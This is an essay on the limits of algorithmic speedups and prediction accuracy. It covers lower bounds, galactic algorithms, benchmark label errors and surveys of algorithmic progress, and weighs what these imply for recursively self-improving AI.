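OpenAI's paper also gives a bound for every matrix size. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions, not counting additions. For matrices with 10,000 rows, this is 500 million, compared with a trillion for the textbook method, so a better exact method can reduce the number of these operations by at most a factor of 2,000. This bound doesn't limit AI, because an AI can use approximate products, and no theorem shows that a mind has to multiply matrices at all.

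Aaronson was more shocked that anybody could prove an exponent above 2 at all. Lower bounds are very hard to prove because they have to rule out every possible program, including ones nobody has imagined. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed that the matrix paper also contained a lower bound for ordinary logic circuits that check whether all the items in a list are different. The number of gates has to grow faster than the length of the list. All earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only proportional to the length, so for half a century mathematicians could barely prove that such a task takes more work than reading the input. Nobody today can prove much more than that for recognising a face or writing an essay.

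Experts have also underestimated how efficient programs can be. The fast Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, has been the standard method since 1965 and takes about $N \log N$ operations for $N$ samples. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) reports another OpenAI proof from November 24, which puts the minimum at about $N\sqrt{\log N}$. For a million samples, that is about 4.5 times fewer operations if constant factors are equal.

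### Faster methods that are never faster

An exponent describes how the work grows as the problem grows, but it leaves out the constant factor that multiplies the work, and this factor is rarely the same for two methods. Suppose the new matrix method needs ten times as much work per basic step as the old one. Its exponent is only 0.12 lower, so it is faster only when $n^{0.12}$ is greater than 10, which means matrices with more than 200 million rows. If the overhead is a factor of 1,000, the matrices must have about $10^{25}$ rows, and each matrix has about as many entries as the Earth has atoms. Maier does not expect the new exponent to change practical computing.

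Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, traces the habit of ignoring such details to 1965, when the mathematician Jack Edmonds chose the word "good" for algorithms whose running time does not grow too quickly. Later theorists took this to mean a running time no greater than some fixed power of the input size $n$, so a method that takes $n^{1000}$ steps counts as good. Edmonds had warned against applying any such criterion rigidly. Theorists now use the term "galactic algorithms" for methods too slow ever to run in our universe.

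The most extreme recent example concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. The task is to find values for $n$ yes-or-no variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes $2^n$ attempts. Theorists had long assumed that the work must grow exponentially with $n$, and had derived many other lower bounds from this assumption, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose work grows more slowly than any exponential function of $n$.

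In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's version of the algorithm uses brute force on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. So the refutation removes the basis for a family of supposed limits without speeding up any computation anyone could ever run. The practical limit on how fast 3-SAT can be solved may be higher than people thought, or unchanged.

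### An optimal algorithm with an unknown running time

Suppose an engineer wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects all the towns is the minimum spanning tree. A program finds it by comparing costs, and the question is how the work grows with $m$, the number of possible links.

In 2002, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm for this task and proved that it was optimal up to a constant factor, although they didn't know how fast it was. The algorithm breaks the network into pieces of about $\log\log\log n$ towns, where $n$ is the total number of towns, so with a million towns each piece has about two. The pieces are small enough for a program to examine every possible strategy for comparing costs and use the best one. The rest of the work takes time proportional to $m$. Because the search would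 find any faster strategy for the pieces, the whole algorithm is always about as fast as the best possible one.

The running time had to be at least proportional to $m$, since a program has to consider every link. The best proven upper limit was higher by a factor that never exceeds 4 on any network that could physically exist. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Song, 2026) removed this factor in November. It proved that the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to $m$, and by Pettie and Ramachandran's result, so does the running time. The 2002 algorithm had therefore run in linear time for 24 years before anyone could prove it.

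Aaronson (2026) writes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that this had been a huge open problem for decades. Khanna and his colleagues credit the main ideas entirely to OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra, and describe their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. People who had worked on the problem for years were evidently stuck well short of the limit of what could be proved.

The result settles how the work grows, but not the exact amount. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) puts the worst case for the best possible method between 1.641 and 5.824 comparisons per link. The first explicit upper bound after Khanna's proof was 944. Further research can improve on the 5.824 by a factor of at most 3.55, counting only comparisons in the worst case.

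The lower figure needs a more elaborate argument than the one for sorting. Six towns with a link between every pair have 15 links and 1,296 possible spanning trees, so counting answers proves only that a program needs at least 11 comparisons. Bosagh Zadeh gets to 16 by dividing the towns into two groups of three, with the cheapest links inside one group, the next cheapest inside the other, and the nine most expensive between the groups. The program has to find the most expensive of the three links in each group, which takes two comparisons per group, and the cheapest of the nine links between the groups, which takes eight. At least 12 comparisons could therefore go either way, which gives at least $2^{12}$, or 4,096, paths through the program. There are ten ways to divide the towns, and the finished tree shows which division was used, so two divisions can't share a path. The program therefore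 needs at least 40,960 paths, but 15 comparisons allow only 32,768.

### Why nobody can automate the search for the best program

Pettie and Ramachandran's trick can't be extended to a perfect optimiser, which would take any program and return the fastest program that does the same job. Such an optimiser would have to recognise when two programs do the same job, which no program can do in every case.

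The proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop. For any program $P$, we can write a program $Q$ that runs $P$, discards its output, and then prints zero. If $P$ stops, $Q$ is equivalent to a program that just prints zero, but if $P$ runs forever, $Q$ never prints anything. A program that could always determine whether two programs are equivalent could therefore be used to determine whether any $P$ stops, which Turing proved impossible.

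Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial property of what a program does. In *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that this would be an obstacle for a self-improving AI, because no test can tell for every program whether it is very intelligent. But an AI doesn't need to judge arbitrary programs, and Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose can avoid the problem. Engineers often prove that one particular program is equivalent to another, and programs that search for faster code work on short pieces, where they can test or prove equivalence.

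Manuel Blum's speedup theorem of 1967 shows that some tasks have no best program. For every program that does one of these tasks, another does it enormously faster on all but a finite number of inputs. The speedup can be as large as one likes. For example, it could reduce $t$ steps to roughly $\log_2 t$, so that $2^{1000}$ steps become 1,000, and a still faster program needs about ten. Blum later proved that no procedure can take a program for a task and reliably produce one that is much faster on nearly all inputs.

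A task of a fixed size still has a theoretical ceiling, because the number of steps can't fall forever. In Blum's tasks, the best program keeps changing as the inputs grow, and each new program may need larger inputs before its advantage appears. Blum constructed these tasks for the proof. Nobody has shown that any useful task behaves this way, and sorting doesn't.

### Running every program at once

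For any task where a program can quickly check an answer, such as finding the factors of a large number, anyone can write a program today whose running time grows as slowly as possible. Leonid Levin described the method in 1973.

Levin's universal search runs all possible programs side by side and checks their answers. A program $l$ bits long gets about $1/2^l$ of the time. If the best program would need $t$ steps, including the check, the universal search takes about $2^l \times t$ steps. The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so the universal search is optimal by the usual standard, which ignores constant factors.

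For a 1,000-bit program, about 125 characters of text, the factor is $2^{1000}$. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second since the Big Bang would by now have run programs of about 118 bits, or 15 characters, for a single step. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) calls this kind of search theoretically optimal but computationally infeasible. A proof of optimality may therefore be a poor guide to the practical ceiling, since the constant hides everything that makes real programming difficult.

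Marcus Hutter found a variant in 2002 that removes the enormous multiplier. Hutter's program starts with any correct program for a task, however slow, and divides its time between three jobs. It searches through all possible proofs for faster programs that provably give the same results, it works out which of those will be quickest on the input at hand, and it runs that one. If $p$ is a program with a proven time limit $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

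$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that depend on $p$ but not on $x$.

So for large enough problems, Hutter's program takes little more than five times as long as the best program that has such a proof. But $c_p$ grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the proof is 1,000 bits long, the search for it takes something like $2^{1000}$ steps. This delay is still impractically long, but it comes once at the start instead of multiplying the running time. An intelligent searcher can ignore nearly all programs and proofs without trying them, which neither method can do. No theorem limits how good a searcher can get at this on the tasks people care about.

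### How much a program can learn from itself

Matt Mahoney tried to find a limit on self-improvement using a measure of information called algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce a given result. His argument, as Yampolskiy summarises it, concerns a program that writes an improved version of itself, which writes another, and so on.

If nothing comes in from outside, the $n$th version is barely more complex than the original program, because anyone who has the original can reproduce the $n$th version by running the rewriting process $n$ times. The only other information they need is the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits to write down. A million rounds of rewriting therefore add only about 20 bits of information. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that self-improvement could gain very little knowledge in practice.

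The mathematics is right, but the measure ignores running time, which efficiency depends on. Consider a program that teaches itself Go, as AlphaGo Zero did. If it generates its random moves from a formula, then the rules of Go, the original code and the number of games determine everything it will learn. It gains almost no information in Mahoney's sense, yet it goes from random play to superhuman play. A perfect Go program has low complexity too, since a short program could find the best move by examining every possible game, though this would take impractically long. Mahoney's limit also doesn't apply to a self-improving AI that takes in outside information by reading books or running experiments.

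Yampolskiy's own attempt at an impossibility proof has a similar gap. He argues that a program that can't solve a problem can't rewrite itself into one that can, because the rewriting would count as part of the original program's solution. This is true of a program with unlimited time. But a program that would take a thousand years to solve a problem directly might still spend a week writing a better program that solves it in a day.

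### Does complexity theory put a cap on AI?

Some critics of AI risk have argued that lower bounds imply a general limit on intelligence. The technologist Ramez Naam wrote that most interesting problems get harder much faster than they get bigger, and that designing a mind is probably one of them. Naam calculated that if the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself.

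The 70% figure doesn't fit the example. It comes from $\sqrt{2}/2$, which would be right if the team could only build an AI as intelligent as itself, but in the example it built one twice as intelligent. In a follow-up, Naam starts with an intelligence of 1 that can create an intelligence of 2. If difficulty grows with the square of intelligence, an AI of intelligence $x$ can create one of $2\sqrt{x}$, so the series runs 2, 2.83, 3.36, 3.67 and levels off at 4. Progress still stops, as Naam says, but until then each generation is better than the one before. Nobody knows whether difficulty does grow with the square.

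*Complexity no Bar to AI* fills in the steps of the general argument:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent faces are of a kind whose difficulty explodes with size.
2. Agents can therefore solve only small cases of these tasks.
3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger cases than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger cases brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.

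Gwern thinks that the conclusion would follow if the premises were true, but that every one of them is questionable or false.

The first premise depends on what counts as solving a task. The proofs and conjectures about hard problems mostly concern programs that must find the perfect answer in every possible case. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, the worst-case running time of every known exact method grows extremely fast as cities are added. Yet people have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, they had a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Companies also routinely use 3-SAT programs in computer security, even though these programs can't solve the worst cases in a practical amount of time.

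Gwern also disputes the third premise, arguing that better code and specialised hardware can make a program several orders of magnitude faster, so one agent might handle much larger problems than another. How much larger depends on how fast the work grows with the problem size $n$. If the work grows as $n^2$, a program that is 1,000 times more efficient can handle problems 32 times as large. If it grows as $2^n$, the same gain raises $n$ by only ten, from 100 to 110 for example, and the third premise is right. So for the hardest tasks, Gwern's case has to rest on easier instances and approximate answers. Gwern adds that a powerful AI could obtain more computers, which is a good reply to Naam but has no bearing on what software can do with a fixed amount of hardware.

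The most famous conjecture in this field, P ≠ NP, would not rescue the argument. It says that for some problems whose answers a program can check quickly, no program can find the answers quickly in every case. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart of it, and Aaronson put the chance that P ≠ NP is true at 96%. But Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, remarks that the conjecture would plausibly limit human brains as much as computers. To outdo people, machines would only need better rules of thumb than the imperfect ones people evolved.

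Machines now seem to have such rules for some of the tasks Naam had in mind. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, gave Astra unsolved cases from public collections of optimisation problems, a family that includes scheduling and the travelling salesman. Commercial software had failed to solve some of them for nine years. Working alone for about half an hour on each, Astra outperformed all human-designed software by writing algorithms specific to that case. This is good evidence that the older programs fell well short of what was possible on these problems, though worst-case theory had given no reason to expect it. We can infer little from the result about efficiency on equal hardware, because half an hour of a frontier model's time is a great deal of computation.

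## Why accuracy has a limit of its own

Lower bounds set a minimum on the computation a program needs to get a right answer. For some tasks, though, no amount of computation is enough, because the program's input doesn't contain the information that determines the answer.

Suppose a program has to decide from a form listing two symptoms whether a patient has illness A or illness B. Among patients with identical forms, 90% have A and 10% have B. The program can't tell these patients apart, so the best it can do is always answer A, which is right 90% of the time. If it instead answered A at random for 90% of the patients and B for the rest, it would be right only 82% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1$). No program that sees only the form can get the error rate below 10%, and this remaining error is called irreducible error.

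Irreducible error depends on the information a program receives. A blood test might reduce it by adding information, but a faster computer or a better program cannot. Once a program has reached 90% accuracy on the two-symptom forms, better software can only match that accuracy with less computation.

### What it costs to approach the limit

Developers of language models usually track a quantity called loss instead of accuracy. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and its loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The same measure works for the two illnesses. The best possible program gives A a probability of 90% and B a probability of 10%, and its average loss in bits is

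$$-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47.$$

The program is perfect, yet its loss is well above zero.

As developers use more computation $C$ in training, the loss tends to fall along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b},$$

where $L_\infty$ is the irreducible loss, and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that researchers estimate from experiments. The second term is the reducible part. Halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much computation. If $b$ is 0.05, a value assumed here for illustration, that is $2^{20}$, or about a million times as much. If $b$ is 0.1, it is about a thousand times as much.

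Suppose the loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is irreducible. With $b = 0.05$, a million times more computation lowers the loss only to 1.85. Software that makes every operation ten times as effective cuts the reducible part by 11%, which lowers the total loss by less than 2%. Someone looking at a graph of total loss could easily miss a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency.

Researchers can't observe $L_\infty$ directly, so they estimate it by fitting the curve to the results they have. The fitted constant may include errors that a different kind of program would avoid.

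### When the answer key is wrong

Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare programs, also limit measured accuracy when some of their official answers are wrong. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a program that is always right scores 95%. A program can score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on a test where programs choose which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. For example, in a passage about an old stone church "amid the fields", the fields could be enclosed farmland or an open plain. The best published systems had scored between about 79% and 83% for years. Philippov's team took one set of answers from OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 and marked it against three versions of the answer key. The answers scored 85.4% on the original key, 91.8% on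 a version that other researchers had corrected in 2022, and 95.6% after professional lexicographers had reviewed the most doubtful items. About 70% of the model's apparent errors on the original key therefore came from the key itself.

The last figure may be a little too high. AI models chose the 363 items for the lexicographers to review, and the other 4,554 answers kept their 2022 labels. If the models made the same mistake as the old key on an item, nobody would have noticed. The three lexicographers often disagreed about the hard items, and the team dropped 29 items because all three chose different answers. On such items the dictionary's distinctions are finer than experts can reliably apply, so it is unclear what a correct answer would be.

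As programs improve, they make fewer real mistakes, and faulty labels account for a larger share of the errors that remain. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) found this pattern in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. About 11% of the labels in its 50,000-picture validation set are wrong. But all 66 programs in the main comparison were marked wrong on 1,892 of the pictures, and among those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which is what people usually imagine a hard case to be.

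Coding tests have the same problem. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that the best score on this test of software repairs rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 27.6% of problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had flawed checks that reject correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole test, which could account for most of the 19% that the best model still got wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in another coding test, SWE-Bench Pro, are broken.

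Test makers can badly underestimate their own error rates. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems written and reviewed by experts. Epoch AI's *The Benchmark* estimated that about 1 in 20 of the problems had errors. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them, correcting 135 problems and removing 12. Before that update, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* had estimated that the models of the time would solve fewer than 70% of the problems even with unlimited attempts. Errors in the test probably accounted for part of that apparent limit.

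### Plateaus that deep learning broke

When accuracy levels off well below 100%, the cause may be irreducible error or faulty labels. It may also be the limit of the methods in use, as has happened more than once in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples.

Katja Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found steeply diminishing gains in accuracy in many parts of the field:

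- Programs that work out the grammar of a sentence went from 60–77% accuracy in 1989 to 90% in 1992, but were only at about 93% in 2008. These figures come from different tests, so they are only roughly comparable.
- In 1979, one graduate student's program extracted about 40% of the facts correctly from newspaper stories on a few topics such as earthquakes. The computer scientist Ernest Davis thought that systems 35 years later were in the mid-60s, though he warned against comparing the numbers directly.
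- The speech researcher Roger K. Moore claimed that programs transcribing conversations were approaching a floor of 20–50% errors.

Moore was not alone in this. Econlib (2010) quotes the writer Robert Fortner as saying that the accuracy of speech recognition "flat-lined in 2001, before reaching human levels". People were doing better with the same sounds, which was a reason to doubt that the error floor was irreducible.

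Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, broke through several of these plateaus, so Moore's floor was a practical limit of the methods of his time. An early sign appears in Grace's report, which includes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun describing how AlexNet reached 15% error on ImageNet in 2012 when everyone else was at 25%. *Performance trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) reports that Microsoft's speech recognition system had a word error rate of 6.3% on a standard set of telephone conversations by 2016.

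Progress on language took longer. In January 2017, srconstantin saw no clear sign that deep learning was beating the existing trend on language tasks, which was a fair reading of the data but soon went out of date. On the word-sense test, the best language model now scores 92.1% and the best specialised system 86.1%, both marked with the 2022 key.

Some plateaus in accuracy have lasted. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the best programs of 1998 made errors on 0.7–0.8% of the digits. The error rate fell to 0.4% within five years, but only to 0.21% by about 2017. Accuracy may be close to its limit here, because people sometimes write digits that nobody can read with certainty.

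### Diminishing returns depend on the scale

Whether progress is slowing also depends on how people measure it. If a program starts at 80% accuracy and halves its error rate every year, its accuracy rises by 10 percentage points in the first year, 5 in the second and 2.5 in the third. The yearly gain in accuracy shrinks even though the error rate falls by the same proportion each year.

| Year | Accuracy | Gain in points | Times the error has halved | Average tasks per mistake |
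|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | – | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 90% | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 95% | 5 | 2 | 20 |
| 3 | 97.5% | 2.5 | 3 | 40 |
| 4 | 98.75% | 1.25 | 4 | 80 |

When the error rate halves at a steady pace, accuracy gains shrink in percentage points, but the number of tasks per mistake grows faster and faster. Grace notes more generally that progress which is slowing by one measure is always accelerating by some other measure. In January 2017, srconstantin called image recognition a slowing field because its gains in percentage points were shrinking, but withdrew the claim within weeks. *More on progress in image recognition* (srconstantin, 2017) instead plots the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises by the same amount each time the error halves. On that scale, progress on ImageNet looks like a straight line.

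*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives a more extreme case. Engineers often measure reliability by the mean time between failures. If a system's reliability rises to 100%, this measure goes to infinity, even though the system has merely stopped making mistakes on one kind of task. Ord compares this infinity to one that appeared at the edge of a black hole in an early mathematical description. Physicists took decades to establish that the black hole infinity came from the choice of coordinates and had no physical meaning.

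Ord applies the same caution to the time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR of how long a task AI can complete, based on the time a person would need. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks of any length, for the kinds of computer work in METR's test. It might still lack creativity, and another system might do the same work with far less computation.

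Elo ratings, which measure strength in chess and Go, can understate growth. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten. Grace found that chess programs have gained about 50 points a year over several decades. That is linear growth in rating but exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, which rise by a third each year and tenfold every eight years. If we ignore draws and count the percentage of games won, progress nearly stops, since odds of 10 to 1 are already 91%, 100 to 1 is 99%, and 1,000 to 1 is 99.9%. Ord thinks it is unclear whether progress is better described as linear or exponential.

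Changing the scale can't remove a limit, though. With the two-symptom forms, a program makes a mistake at least once every ten patients on average, so its tasks per mistake can't exceed ten. Ord also points out that taking a logarithm doesn't put a limit on unlimited growth. If the odds rise without end, the Elo rating does too, only more slowly.

The best scale depends on what people want the program for. In a 100-step job that any single mistake ruins, a program that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds in only 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes an unreliable program useful. Grace suggests measuring results on the same scale as the effort put in when predicting whether self-improvement will accelerate.

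### Solved games and open-ended tasks

In 2007, the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that checkers ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their program can't lose, so no future program can get a better result against it. Programmers could still write one that needs less computation to play perfectly, or one that wins more often against people by setting traps.

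In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) uses even simpler games to ask whether intelligence has a maximum. If the world consisted only of tic-tac-toe, the most intelligent behavior possible would be to follow the best strategy, which is easy to find. Chess also has a best strategy, but as with Go, finding it would mean examining every possible game, which Hutter calls computationally infeasible in our universe. Chess programs can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it.

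Some people conclude from cases like these that even unlimited intelligence would add little. No mind could cut the number of comparisons merge sort needs for a list of 1,000 items by more than a few percent, or score above 90% on the two-symptom forms. If most useful work is like this, and people already do much of it nearly as well as possible, a far more intelligent machine would have only a modest advantage over them. Ord agrees that some limits of this kind exist, noting that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could lose a game that started out unbalanced.

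One weakness of this argument is that it treats each task as fixed. A doctor can order a blood test, and a programmer can sort numbers without comparing them. Part of being intelligent is noticing that the task can change, although a blood test still takes time and money, however much the doctor thinks.

Many valuable tasks also have no highest possible score. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 mathematics problems that were unsolved in August 2026. A model that solved them all would score 100% and make the benchmark useless, but mathematicians would still have other questions to answer. Inventing medicines and writing software are open-ended in the same way. Progress on such tasks may still require vastly more computation, as when halving the reducible loss takes a million times more.

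Competition can make small advantages important even when ability has an upper limit. Hutter imagines a society of agents that are all close to the maximum, in which a tiny advantage decides who survives, much as a split second decides a race. But he also warns against rescaling the measure to make the advantage look large. If $I$ is a chess program's skill and perfect play is 1, then $1/(1-I)$ goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play, but Hutter doubts that this would be a real explosion of intelligence.

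Hutter's measure of general intelligence, an agent's average performance over all the environments it might face, also has a maximum. Nobody knows how close humans are to it. Hutter sees no good argument that they are already near the best possible at achieving their goals, but he can't rule it out.

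## The record of progress in classical algorithms

Programmers have been looking for faster ways to sort, search, schedule and factor since the 1940s, so classical algorithms have a much longer record of progress than modern AI. Many of these problems also have proven lower bounds, so we can count how often people have already reached the limit.

### Six fields that were easy to measure

Grace's 2013 report covers six fields, one of them machine learning. Overall, Grace found that gains from better algorithms had been 50–100% as large as gains from better hardware. Outside machine learning, the evidence varies a lot in quality:

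| Field | Progress | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (logic puzzles like 3-SAT) | Solving time fell by very roughly 10–20% a year | Only three contests, from 2007 to 2011 |
| Chess and Go | Ratings rose fairly steadily for decades | Hardware's share, about half, is very uncertain |
| Factoring large numbers | The record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Computing power also grew 10,000-fold |
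| Physics simulations | Software and hardware contributed about equally | Many figures come from a report that apparently aimed to win support for such simulations |
| Mixed-integer programming (a kind of planning problem) | Speed doubled every year | The field attracted attention because it was fast |

The 50–100% range is a rough middle estimate, and some fields fall outside it. Suppose hardware becomes 1,000 times faster in 15 years. SAT solvers whose running time falls 19% each year become about 24 times faster over the same period, which is less than half as many orders of magnitude as the hardware gain. Planning programs that double in speed every year become about 33,000 times faster, which is one and a half times as many orders of magnitude as the hardware gain.

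Grace picked fields where progress was easy to measure, and warned that this choice probably makes progress look faster than it usually is. People tend to write about algorithms that have improved quickly, and developers often work hardest on whatever the benchmark measures. Grace therefore trusted contests planned in advance more than examples chosen afterwards.

Measured progress in SAT can depend heavily on which puzzles are chosen. On industrial and handmade puzzles reused from one contest to the next, the best time fell by 19% a year, which would make programs about four times faster in seven years. The SAT researcher João Marques-Silva had separately chosen puzzles to illustrate how fast the field was moving. One of them took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.01 seconds in 2001, a 180,000-fold gain. Faster hardware may explain some of that, and SAT programs may have improved faster in the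 1990s, but a gap this large must owe a lot to the choice of puzzle. Even Marques-Silva's list included one puzzle that no program could finish within the time limit in any year.

### The planning problem that ran 43 million times faster

The best-known figure in this literature comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, which brianpeiris quotes in *Algorithms Rule Performance*. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about one minute in 2003. The advisers split this 43-million-fold gain into a factor of about 1,000 from faster processors and a factor of about 43,000 from better algorithms.

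The problem is an example of linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan within a set of limits, such as how much each factory can make, when all the costs and limits are proportional to the quantities involved. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what is almost certainly the same test. In November 2002, Bixby began running the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial program, on a planning problem with 1,584,000 variables. It took 29.8 days on a 2.0 GHz computer. On the same type of computer, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, making it about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version.

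Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000 gives 82 years. So the software factor comes from timing real programs, while the factor of 1,000 appears to be a round estimate of how much slower a 1988 computer would have been.

Grace thought that someone had very likely chosen this example for its large speedup. The problem's size probably increased the speedup too, because better algorithms usually save more on larger problems. At 1.6 million variables, it suited the software of 2003. People in 1988 would have been solving much smaller problems, on which the later versions would probably have gained less.

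But related software improved almost as fast on a much wider set of problems. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of trucks to send. Bixby reports tests of CPLEX on 1,852 real problems, after removing several hundred that were too easy. Between the 1991 and 2007 versions, CPLEX became 29,530 times faster, or about 1.9 times faster each year. Including the gains of a competing program, Gurobi, brings the total speedup to about 1.3 million times by 2017. Bixby's slides carry Gurobi's copyright, so he had a commercial interest in the result. But Hernandez and Brown give a similar rate, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years.

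So the planning problem was fairly typical of its field, but the field was unusual. Hernandez and Brown knew of no related field with greater measured progress in software over the period. Companies had long been willing to pay for faster planning software, and regular commercial releases made its progress easy to track.

### A survey of 113 textbook problems

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) reviewed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and grouped algorithms into 113 families, one for each problem. They included only exact methods, and counted an improvement only if it made the worst-case work grow more slowly with the size of the problem. By this standard, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

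One family of algorithms finds the consecutive stretch of a list of gains and losses with the highest total. In 1977, Ulf Grenander proposed trying every possible start and end and adding up the numbers in between, which takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ numbers. By 1982, other methods had reduced this to $n^2$, then $n\log n$, and finally $n$. The last method reads the list once, keeping a running total and restarting from zero whenever the total becomes negative. For a million numbers, that is a trillion-fold gain in five years. Hardware improved only about 30,000-fold in 30 years, according to a talk by the MIT researcher Jayson Lynch reported by Gill (2024) in *CCC @ AAAS*. The number of steps can't grow more slowly than $n$, because a program has to read every number.

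For a list of only a thousand numbers, the same change is a million-fold gain. This dependence on size affects the results for all the families:

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Just under half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, even for large problems. Another 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, mostly because a method whose work grew as a fixed power of $n$ replaced one whose work grew exponentially. At the median rate of improvement for problems with a million items, an algorithm becomes eight times faster in 15 years. Over the same length of time, software improvements alone made the planning problem run 43,000 times faster.

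Measuring progress by growth rates could exaggerate it if newer algorithms had much larger constant factors, as the fast methods for multiplying matrices do. Sherry and Thompson checked this by counting the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families. They found nearly the same gains as they had using growth rates, but warn that the families they couldn't check may have the worst constants.

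The survey also misses much practical progress. Mixed-integer programming solvers became a million times faster on real problems, but their worst-case work still grows exponentially, so Sherry and Thompson's method would count this as no improvement. Some of the families that "never improved" may therefore have programs that are now far faster in practice than the originals.

### How many algorithms have reached the limit

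Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, looked up the best lower bound for each of these 113 families. In 64% of them, the best known algorithm already matches the bound's growth rate, so nobody can improve that rate. Liu considers another 15% close to optimal because the gap grows more slowly than $n$. Some of those gaps could still be large, since a gap of $\sqrt{n}$ is a factor of 1,000 for a million items.

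Liu ignores constant factors, so an algorithm that always did 1,000 times more work than necessary would still count as optimal. Liu also notes that textbook problems are likely to be especially well studied, so the share with optimal algorithms is probably lower among problems in general.

About 15% of the bounds depend on unproven conjectures. Liu counted the NP-hard problems, which have no fast exact method if P ≠ NP, as having reached an exponential limit. That now looks too generous, because 3-SAT is NP-hard and the running time of its new algorithm grows more slowly than any exponential. The same result undermines the bounds for two other families, one of which compares DNA sequences, because they rely on a stronger version of the refuted hypothesis. But leaving out the hardest problems makes little difference to the share of families that are optimal. Of the 82 families whose work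 grows as a fixed power of $n$, Liu found 50 (61%) optimal, and at most two of those depend on the refuted hypothesis.

A gap between an algorithm's running time and the known lower bound may exist because the bound is too low. For both minimum spanning trees and matrix multiplication, the only lower bound Liu could list was the time needed to read the input. The proofs of autumn 2026 closed both gaps, partly by raising the bound for matrix multiplication.

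These limits also apply only to exact answers and only to the number of steps. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examines 118 problems and finds that allowing some error greatly slowed the growth of work with problem size for only about 20% of them, though the gains in those cases could be enormous. It concludes that deep learning, whose answers are always approximate, may not find reliable shortcuts for most problems. However, the survey covers methods with a guaranteed limit on the error, and practical methods often do much better than any guarantee, as they do for the travelling salesman problem.

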